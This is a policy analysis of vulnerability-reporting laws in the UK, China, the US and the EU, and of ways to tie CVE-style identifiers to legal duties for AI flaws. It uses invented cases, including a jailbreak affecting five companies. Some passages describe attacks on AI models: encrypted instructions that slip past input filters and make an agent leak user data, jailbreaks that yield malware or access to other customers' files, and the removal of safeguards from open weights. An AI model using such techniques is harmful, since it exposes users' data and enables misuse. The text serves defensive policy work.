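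Under the UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, essential services and cloud providers, except small cloud providers, must report significant incidents to a regulator within 72 hours. A hosted AI service can fall under these rules if it counts as cloud computing. Organisations also generally have 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the Information Commissioner, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In the Tallymail case, a British hospital could have to make both reports, but an unexploited prompt injection flaw would not require either.

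The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to set stricter rules. The bill extends the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It requires a first incident report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72 hours, both copied to the NCSC. It also extends reporting to incidents that could have had a significant impact but did not. Most of these duties need further regulations before they apply. They would bring Britain closer to the EU's NIS2 Directive, but the bill has no equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act's duty on manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities.

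### China's 48 hours

China's rule is the broadest of those discussed here. The *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in force since 1 September 2021, require suppliers of software and hardware to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The report must include the product's name and version, the technical details, and the possible harm and its extent. The duty applies even if no fix exists and no one has exploited the flaw.

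In the example of Tallybook, the invented accounting program, no attacker had used the flaw when Ines privately reported it to Norvane, so the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would not have required Norvane to report it. If Norvane also sold Tallybook in China, it would have had to give the ministry the details within 48 hours, almost nine weeks before the fix.

Critics argue that China's reporting rules give the state a supply of unrepaired vulnerabilities that it could use in attacks. The rules require the reports to be shared with the police ministry's notification centre and the national response team, CNCERT/CC. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso argued in a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council that the reports also reach organisations linked to the Ministry of State Security, which conducts espionage. A government that receives early reports can also warn its hospitals and banks sooner, but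 it can do this and still use the vulnerabilities in attacks.

The rules do not exempt AI products. A coding agent that customers install is software, so its supplier must report a flaw that lets attackers run commands within 48 hours of learning of it. A company that runs a network service must verify and repair vulnerabilities in its own systems immediately, but the 48-hour reporting duty applies to suppliers of products. A Chinese chatbot that people use only in a browser may therefore fall outside that duty, much as it would under the Cyber Resilience Act. If its developer also offers an app, the app is a product, though the regulations are less explicit than EU law about the servers behind it.

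A jailbreak fits better under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023. A provider that finds its service generating illegal content must stop the output, retrain the model or take similar steps, and report to the authorities. The measures set no fixed deadline. The reporting duty covers a flaw that CVE leaves out, but it applies only to content that is illegal under Chinese law, including political speech. The measures would therefore be a poor model for countries that mainly want to know about dangerous capabilities.

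Incidents have separate and much shorter deadlines. Under Chinese measures in force since 1 November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious cybersecurity incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four hours. A leak of more than one million people's personal data counts as serious. The deadlines also apply to AI services, and they leave little time to find out whether a model caused the incident.

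Chinese databases assign their own identifiers. The China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD), run by CNCERT/CC, assigned CNVD-2025-04094 to a flaw in Ollama that let outsiders use a model server without logging in. The industry ministry's platform appears to have a specialist collection for AI products. Suppliers can make a valid report without a CNVD number or a CVE ID, and the 48-hour reporting period starts even if the flaw has neither.

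The 2021 rules can also make it harder to get a CVE ID. They forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished vulnerability to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier. A researcher in Shanghai who found a flaw in a Chinese AI agent could tell its maker, but might break the law by sending the details to MITRE or CERT/CC to request an ID. A Chinese supplier that is a CNA can avoid this problem because it can reserve an ID without describing the flaw to anyone abroad.

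The ministry has shown that it expects prompt reports even where the duty to report is doubtful. In December 2021, it suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had told the Apache Software Foundation about Log4Shell but had not promptly told the ministry. Alibaba had found the flaw in another organisation's product, and the regulations encourage but do not require such finders to report. An AI company that finds flaws in open-source libraries would be unwise to treat reporting them to the ministry as optional.

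### The rules side by side

| Country | Rule | Who must act | Trigger | Report to | Deadline | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | BOD 26-04 | Federal civilian agencies | Vulnerability | Nobody; the duty is to repair | From 3 days | CVE ID needed for a KEV listing |
| US | BOD 20-01 | Federal civilian agencies | Vulnerability that may affect others | CISA | Immediately | None |
| US | SB 53 (California) | Developers of the largest models | Incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if lives are at risk | None |
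| US | RAISE Act (New York), from 1 January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Incident | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | None |
| UK | AI security code | Developers and operators, voluntarily | Neither; they publish a disclosure policy | Nobody | None | None |
| UK | 2018 network regulations | Essential services and larger cloud providers | Incident | Sector regulator or Information Commissioner | 72 hours | None |
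| China | 2021 vulnerability rules | Product suppliers | Vulnerability, exploited or not | Industry ministry | 48 hours | None |
| China | 2023 generative AI measures | Service providers | Illegal output | Relevant authorities | No fixed limit | None |
| China | 2025 incident measures | Network operators | Incident | Regulators or police, depending on the operator | Usually 1 to 4 hours | None |

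## Ways to tie identifiers to legal duties

Of the rules described so far, only the American directive on repairs makes a legal duty depend on a CVE ID. Legislators who want to go further could tie identifiers to duties in four ways. The categories are analytical, and no statute uses these names.

| Link | What the law would provide | Nearest existing rule | Proposed for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A repair deadline starts when an authority lists the identifier | BOD 26-04 in the US | No known proposal |
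| Evidence | A published identifier helps to prove that a company knew of a flaw by a certain date | The Cyber Resilience Act's ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities | No known proposal |
| Reference key | Everyone who reports one flaw to an authority uses the same identifier | None; the CRA's single filing to several authorities comes closest | In part, by Longpre and colleagues |
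| Duty in itself | The maker must assign an identifier and publish a record | The CRA's duty to publish repaired vulnerabilities, which needs no identifier | No known proposal |

### A listing that starts a deadline

Under BOD 26-04, a federal agency's deadline for repairing a flaw depends partly on whether CISA has listed the flaw's CVE ID in its KEV catalog. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure group disclose.io, worked out the deadlines for eleven flaws that CISA added between 24 and 27 August. Agencies had three days to repair six of the flaws and fourteen days to repair the other five.

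These deadlines are starting to apply to private companies. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is requiring cloud providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026. An AI company that sells a hosted assistant through FedRAMP will have to follow those rules.

A trigger written for AI would have to place the duty on whoever can make the repair, which for a hosted model is the provider. It would also need to define repair more broadly, because switching off an agent's access to email can stop an attack the same day, while retraining takes weeks and may not work.

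The duty also can't depend only on the listing. *Policy Pulse* reports that CISA, in its August guidance, says the CVE Program "is not a comprehensive list of cybersecurity vulnerabilities" and tells agencies to repair certain flaws that have no ID, such as those in one organisation's own web application. A law for AI would need a similar clause, because otherwise a provider could avoid every deadline by not assigning IDs to its flaws.

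A CNA or a Root would settle disputes over whether to assign an ID, and CISA would then settle disputes over whether to list it. This works while the duty binds only agencies that CISA oversees. If a private company risked a fine, it would want a court to review the listing, and a finder would want someone to review a CNA's refusal to assign an ID, because no deadline would apply without one.

### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

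In 2024 Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for security problems, found that organisations took a median of 174 days to repair flaws listed in the KEV catalog and 621 days to repair others. That difference overstates the catalog's effect, since attackers were already using the listed flaws and organisations would have hurried to repair them anyway. Bitsight's comparison between organisations is better evidence. Federal agencies, which were ordered to meet the catalog's deadlines, were 56 percent more likely to do so than organisations that merely had access to the same list.

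Listing flaws seems to have less effect when organisations have no legal duty to fix them. According to Verizon's 2026 data breach report, as summarised in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026), organisations fully repaired only 26 percent of KEV flaws last year, and the median repair time rose from 32 to 43 days. The security company Tenable puts the share repaired the year before at 38 percent. Most of these organisations had no legal deadline, and they also had more flaws to fix, so the decline does not show that deadlines fail.

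The threat of publication pushes vendors to fix flaws even without a law. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times once a flaw became public. Google's Project Zero, which sets a 90-day disclosure deadline, reported that in 2021 vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found, down from about 80 in 2018.

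Short deadlines also carry risks. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages in one week of November at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA), and cites reporting that hurried patches may be to blame. A model retrained in three days could start refusing legitimate requests or become vulnerable to a jailbreak that an earlier version resisted. A short deadline for containing the attack and a longer one for repairing the model would suit AI better, though nobody appears to have proposed this.

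### A published ID as proof of knowledge

In 2017, attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax through CVE-2017-5638, a flaw in the Apache Struts web framework. A fix had been public for about two months. The breach exposed data on some 147 million people, and Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million. The US Federal Trade Commission cited the case in January 2022 when it warned companies to fix the Log4Shell vulnerability or risk legal action. Equifax only used the faulty software, but a published CVE record can count against a software maker in the same way.

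Under the CRA, this will matter for products sold in the EU from December 2027. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, gives identifiers another use. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for certain harm to people without proof of negligence. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the technical knowledge of the time. That defence would be very hard to sustain if a CVE Record describing the defect existed before the product did.

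The publication date is the one that counts. A reservation date proves little, because CNAs can reserve numbers in bulk before they know of any flaws to assign them to. But the publication date shows only the latest a company could have learned of a flaw, since the finder may have emailed the company a year earlier.

AI records would need more detail to serve as evidence. If a record lacks a model version and a measured success rate, the developer can argue that the flaw was gone by the time the harm occurred. A record about one company's model does not prove that a competitor with a similar model knew about the flaw. A dated receipt from a coordinator such as CERT/CC would be better proof of knowledge, and it would work for flaws that never get a CVE ID. Courts would decide these disputes and could consider a "disputed" tag on a record, but the tag would not bind them.

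### One number for several reports

In the Tallymail case, the hospital and Norvane report the same leak under three EU laws. An official who receives these reports has to match them by comparing their text, much as administrators did before CVE, and a reference key would remove that need.

The CRA reduces the problem by letting a company send one filing to ENISA and a national response team at once, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several other laws. These measures help a company that would otherwise have to file the same report twice, but they don't connect reports from different organisations.

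For AI, the key would have to cover jailbreaks and other flaws outside CVE, and someone would have to issue it before publication, as CNAs already do with reserved IDs. NIST seems open to change. In its August consultation on the NVD, it asked whether current identifiers are sufficient for an AI-driven environment, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026). An authority should still accept a first report with no key, because a company that must give warning within 24 hours can't wait long for one.

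Somebody must also decide whether two reports describe the same flaw. A coordinator that sees both reports could do this and correct any wrong match later. The stakes are low because a wrong match wastes officials' time but doesn't lead to a fine.

### A duty to number and publish

The strongest link would be a law requiring companies to get an identifier for every qualifying flaw. Voluntary publication has not worked well for hosted services. After an intrusion into Microsoft's Exchange Online in 2023, the US Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers disclose flaws even when customers have nothing to install. According to a March 2026 Atlantic Council report, providers still do not disclose these flaws comprehensively.

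A law of this kind would need a threshold, or providers would have to publish every bug they fix, however minor. The test suggested earlier for hosted services, whether a flaw allows access to customers' data or accounts, could also apply here. The law would also have to specify who makes the final decision. Appeals under CVE's structure eventually reach CISA and MITRE, so an EU law that relied on CVE IDs would let two American organisations influence whether a European company had broken it. ENISA or a national regulator would need its own power to decide.

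### The argument for binding identifiers

The case for these links rests on three premises:

1. Regulators need to know when two reports concern the same flaw.
2. A common identifier gives them this information.
3. Making the identifier legally binding will not spoil the reporting.

The first is largely right. A regulator who receives eleven reports in a month needs to know whether companies face eleven problems or one, and which other companies to warn. This is less urgent when harm has already occurred, because a hospital that is leaking letters needs help whatever the cause.

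The second holds only if those who assign identifiers divide flaws in the same way. Rants of Deranged Squirrel's *VDB Woes* (2026), a series on running vulnerability databases, calls the decision about what counts as one vulnerability "abstraction". This decision is easy in trivial cases but contentious in others, and even large databases of conventional software vulnerabilities differ on it. When Microsoft issued a single CVE ID for Internet Explorer and its successor, Edge, the database VulDB made two entries because it found severe differences between the browsers. Jailbreaks have no equivalent of shared code to examine, so disagreement would be worse, and one body would have to decide for everyone what counts as one flaw.

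### Would companies number fewer flaws?

The third premise is the weakest. A company that publishes a CVE Record now risks some embarrassment. If the record also started a legal deadline or helped a customer sue, publishing would be riskier, and companies that assign CVE identifiers to flaws in their own products could reduce that risk in several ways.

AI companies could assign identifiers to fewer vulnerabilities. In *a CVE dispute*, Stenberg (2026), who leads curl, describes how the project became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) and gained the power to decide what receives an identifier, writing, "it is we who decides". Curl has published 57 vulnerabilities since then. It also recognises a level below its lowest severity grade, for problems that pose a minuscule risk and need extreme conditions. Anyone can read the code behind such a decision because curl is an open project, but nobody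 outside an AI company can do so for a hosted model.

They could also bundle flaws. Since July 2026, Cisco has grouped flaws from its internal security reviews by weakness type and given each group a single ID, according to Everywan's *A CVE is no longer one bug*. One advisory had three IDs with the maximum severity score of 10.0 and no list of individual bugs. Another record, which CIRCL reproduces, covers "multiple internally discovered vulnerabilities" but doesn't include a count. Its description is of errors in following file links, but its weakness type is CWE-1284, which covers unchecked quantities. If attackers exploited one flaw in such a group, CISA could list only the whole group. A company that had blocked that attack could not show it by quoting the ID.

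A bundled record may tell customers more than they would otherwise have learned, because companies often publish nothing when they fix flaws that their own staff found. The CVE Program nevertheless plans to review known bundled records before its stricter rule takes effect.

An AI company can also call the flaw a safety issue, as OpenAI's policy already does with jailbreaks. An attack that leaks data could end up under the same label. *Policy Pulse* describes one that the security company Adversa AI reported to xAI in June. The attacker encrypts instructions so that input filters can't read them, then gets the agent to decrypt and obey them, which leaks the user's name, rough location and prompts. Adversa argues that the fix belongs in the software around the model. A company that sends anything labelled "AI" to its model-safety team would misfile the report. Eleven weeks after reporting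 the attack, Adversa had received an acknowledgement but no substantive answer.

Finally, a company can publish an ID but understate the flaw. Citrix disclosed CVE-2026-8452 on 30 June as a memory error that could cause a denial of service. In August, the security company watchTowr showed that attackers could use it to run code without logging in, and CISA listed it on 26 August with a three-day deadline. Citrix's description may have been an honest mistake, but a law that tied deadlines to the maker's own description would reward companies for understating flaws.

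None of these companies is known to have acted this way because of a legal duty. The clearest example of a duty distorting reports comes from a neighbouring field. In 2016, hackers took data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's security. Uber in effect relabelled the breach as research by paying the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty and having them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. In 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief at the time of the breach, of obstruction.

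There is some evidence that tying deadlines to CVE records does not stop makers from publishing them. CISA began to set deadlines from the KEV catalog in 2021, when CNAs published about 20,000 records, and the annual total had more than doubled by 2025. But the deadlines applied to federal agencies, not makers, so the increase is weak evidence of how makers would respond to a law that punished the company writing the record.

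Whether a company has reason to hide a flaw therefore depends on how the identifier is tied to the legal duty. It has hardly any reason if the identifier is only a reference key, and some if the identifier triggers a duty or serves as evidence. A duty to assign identifiers formally rules out staying silent, but it gives companies the most to gain from bundling and relabelling flaws.

### Making honesty cheaper than silence

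One response is to have someone other than the company decide whether to assign an identifier. CNAs of last resort already do this in some cases, and the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would do it for jailbreaks. An independent assigner would need enough staff, as well as access to old model versions and logs. Only a law could guarantee that access, and nobody appears to have proposed such a power for CVE.

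Another way is to protect companies that report promptly. The CRA partly does this by providing that the mere act of notifying the authorities does not increase a company's liability. A related rule in American courts stops claimants from using a later repair as proof that a product was defective. Aviation goes further. Since the 1970s, pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days have usually escaped a penalty, and the system has collected more than two million reports. An AI law could bar courts from treating a record published within 30 days as an admission of fault, while still letting them use it to show when the company knew about the problem. This too is a suggestion with no known sponsor. However, a company whose sales depend on seeming secure may need a stronger incentive than pilots, who have a personal reason to want safer flights.

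Penalties for concealment have to make up for the low chance of getting caught. If publishing a flaw costs a company *C* and regulators discover concealment with probability *p*, a fine *F* deters concealment only if *pF* is greater than *C*. Suppose publication would cost a provider €1 million in lost sales and legal fees. For downloadable software, where outsiders can compare the old and new versions, *p* might be 50 percent, and a fine of just over €2 million would be enough. For a flaw on the provider's own servers, *p* might be 2 percent, and the fine would have to exceed €50 million. The CRA's maximum fine of €15 million or 2.5 percent of turnover exceeds that only for a company with turnover above €2 billion.

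Raising *p* is therefore as important as raising the fine. Protecting whistleblowers would help, because employees are often the only witnesses, and so would a duty to keep logs. Removal from the CVE Program, the Board's heaviest planned sanction, would not deter a company that already wanted to publish less.

### Governments that hold unrepaired flaws

Triggers and evidence rules use public identifiers, so they give a government nothing secret. The risk comes from laws that require a company to report a flaw before it has a fix. A reference key adds slightly to this risk, because an intruder who copied a regulator's files could use the keys to put together everything several authorities know about one flaw.

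Governments keep some software flaws secret for their own use. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) describe the United States as one of the earliest and most prolific users of flaws unknown to the software's maker. US officials follow a formal process to decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for offensive operations. Healey and Daniel argue that this process must change because AI will produce so many more flaws. The best-known failure involved EternalBlue, an attack on Windows that the NSA reportedly used for more than five years before the Shadow Brokers, a hacking group, published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to disrupt British hospitals and other organisations around the world.

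China's 48-hour rule raises the same worry. Cary and Del Rosso traced where the reports go. Microsoft went further in 2022, suggesting that a rise in Chinese use of unknown flaws probably reflected the rule's first full year. The timing fits, but it is weak evidence that the rule caused the rise. Project Zero had counted a record number of attacks using unknown flaws worldwide in 2021 and attributed this partly to better detection. The research gives good reason to think Chinese spies can see the reports, but less reason to think the reports caused the increase.

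A database of unrepaired flaws can also leak. Former employees told Reuters in 2017 that hackers had broken into Microsoft's internal list of such flaws four years earlier. More than 50 security specialists raised both dangers in an open letter about the draft CRA in October 2023. They wanted the EU to ban governments from using the reports for intelligence or attacks, and to delay notification until 72 hours after a fix was available.

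The final CRA kept the 24-hour deadline, but only for flaws that attackers already exploit. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because after the report several national authorities know about a flaw that perhaps only one criminal group was exploiting. The objection applies much more strongly to China's rule, which also covers flaws known only to the maker and a friendly researcher.

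The Treasury oversees Gold Eagle, the US vulnerability clearinghouse, but it is not clear how it will work with the NVD, according to CyberScoop. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts consider the promises about Gold Eagle overblown but think it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Delayed publication is easier to defend than early reporting to governments. Before a fix exists, anyone who learns the details can use them to do harm, and most users can do little to protect themselves. Arora's results show that makers fix flaws faster when publication is near, which is the reason to limit the delay. A law could require an early warning that names the product and the measures customers can take, while restricting the working attack to the maker and the coordinator until the fix is ready.

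### Flaws, incidents or both?

An advantage of duties triggered by incidents is that nobody has to predict what will go wrong. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, argues that many risks of advanced models appear only after release and depend heavily on context, so AI needs the adverse event reporting that medicine and transport have long used. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 public incidents and found that vendors concentrate on technical vulnerabilities, while most of the incidents concerned harmful content. A law limited to vulnerabilities would miss most of the harmful content incidents.

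Duties to report incidents apply only after someone has been harmed, though, and the reports may never reveal the cause. Duties to report flaws apply earlier but produce far more reports. If attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of vulnerabilities, as VulnCheck estimates, a regulator who received a report on every vulnerability would read about 70 for each one exploited. Many of the other vulnerabilities would still be unrepaired, so attackers would have reason to steal those reports.

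A sensible combination would require reports of serious incidents, whatever their cause, and of flaws in two cases. The first, which the CRA already covers, is when attackers are exploiting the flaw. The second is when the flaw affects several companies' models, because one maker cannot repair the others' products. FLARE-AI offers shared reporting as a voluntary service, so requiring it would go beyond what Longpre and colleagues propose.

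### One jailbreak, five companies

Suppose Ines, the researcher from the Tallybook example, finds a jailbreak that makes models from five invented companies write working malware. Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood run their models on their own servers. Elm publishes its weights, and people have downloaded them 400,000 times. Cedar's assistant can also run commands, and the same prompt makes it open other customers' files. Ines tries the prompt 200 times on each model. It works six times on Dogwood's model and on more than a third of the attempts on each of the others.

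Only Cedar's flaw clearly qualifies under CVE's rules, because it is the only one that gives the attacker access to anything. A wider scheme would need a rule for whether to assign one identifier or five. VulDB normally creates separate entries for very different products but may use a single entry for a very general flaw, such as one in a cryptographic protocol. This jailbreak resembles both cases. The best approach may be to give the method one identifier and link it to an entry for each affected model, though no registry is known to work this way.

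**Reference key.** Ines reports to CERT/CC, which tests the models, reserves the CVE number and tells all five companies on the same day. A week later, Cedar finds that a criminal has read customers' files and notifies ENISA. Alder learns that someone used its model to write malware that shut down a regional power network, and reports to the AI Office. Both companies quote the number, which does them no harm and lets officials see that the theft and the power cut stem from the same vulnerability and that three other models are exposed.

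CISA can list Cedar's flaw, which would start a deadline for federal customers, because the flaw has a CVE ID, evidence of exploitation and a fix. Cedar has already fixed its servers, so those customers mainly need to check whether anyone read their files. Alder's flaw contributed to much greater harm, but it has no CVE ID, so CISA can't list it and no deadline starts.

Elm cannot recall its weights. CISA expects agencies to remove products they can't update, as Gregory (2024) explains. If the scheme covered jailbreaks, CISA could tell agencies to move to a retrained version or stop using the model. That would help agencies whose applications run on the old version. It would not affect a criminal who keeps a copy to write malware. The criminal may not need the jailbreak anyway, since researchers showed in 2023 that they could strip the safeguards from an open model, Llama 2, for less than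 $200.

After CERT/CC publishes, the identifier also becomes **evidence**. None of the five companies can plausibly deny knowing about the jailbreak if a later version still has it. Dogwood might say that it tried the prompt 50 times and saw nothing. At a success rate of 3 percent, there is a 22 percent chance that all 50 attempts would fail, so a court should ask how many attempts Dogwood made. The evidence also applies to Elm's users. A start-up that builds a new product on the old weights six months later has chosen a model with a published flaw, and may have to explain why it added no protection of its own. This link may be the most useful of the four for weights that nobody can recall.

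**Duty in itself.** Suppose the law requires each company to number and publish its own flaw, and leaves the judgement to the company.

| Company | What it does | What a buyer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Calls the jailbreak a safety issue | Nothing |
| Birch | Bundles it with eleven others under one ID | One vague record |
| Cedar | Publishes a full record | One serious flaw |
| Dogwood | Denies that the attack works and adds a filter overnight | Nothing |
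| Elm | Publishes, because anyone can test its weights | One flaw with no complete repair |

Cedar and Elm now look like the least secure of the five. If CERT/CC wrote all the entries from its own tests, the buyer would see five affected models with comparable success rates. The companies could contest the results before a regulator, but their objections alone could not prevent publication.

CERT/CC also has to choose when to publish. The four hosted models can have filters within weeks, but old copies of Elm's model will stay vulnerable for as long as people use them, so waiting for every repair would mean never publishing. CERT/CC could publish the affected versions, the success rates and advice on filtering, and withhold the prompt. Anyone who already has the prompt, whether a criminal or an intelligence agency, would soon find it of little use against the hosted models, but it would still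 work against any product running Elm's old weights without a filter.
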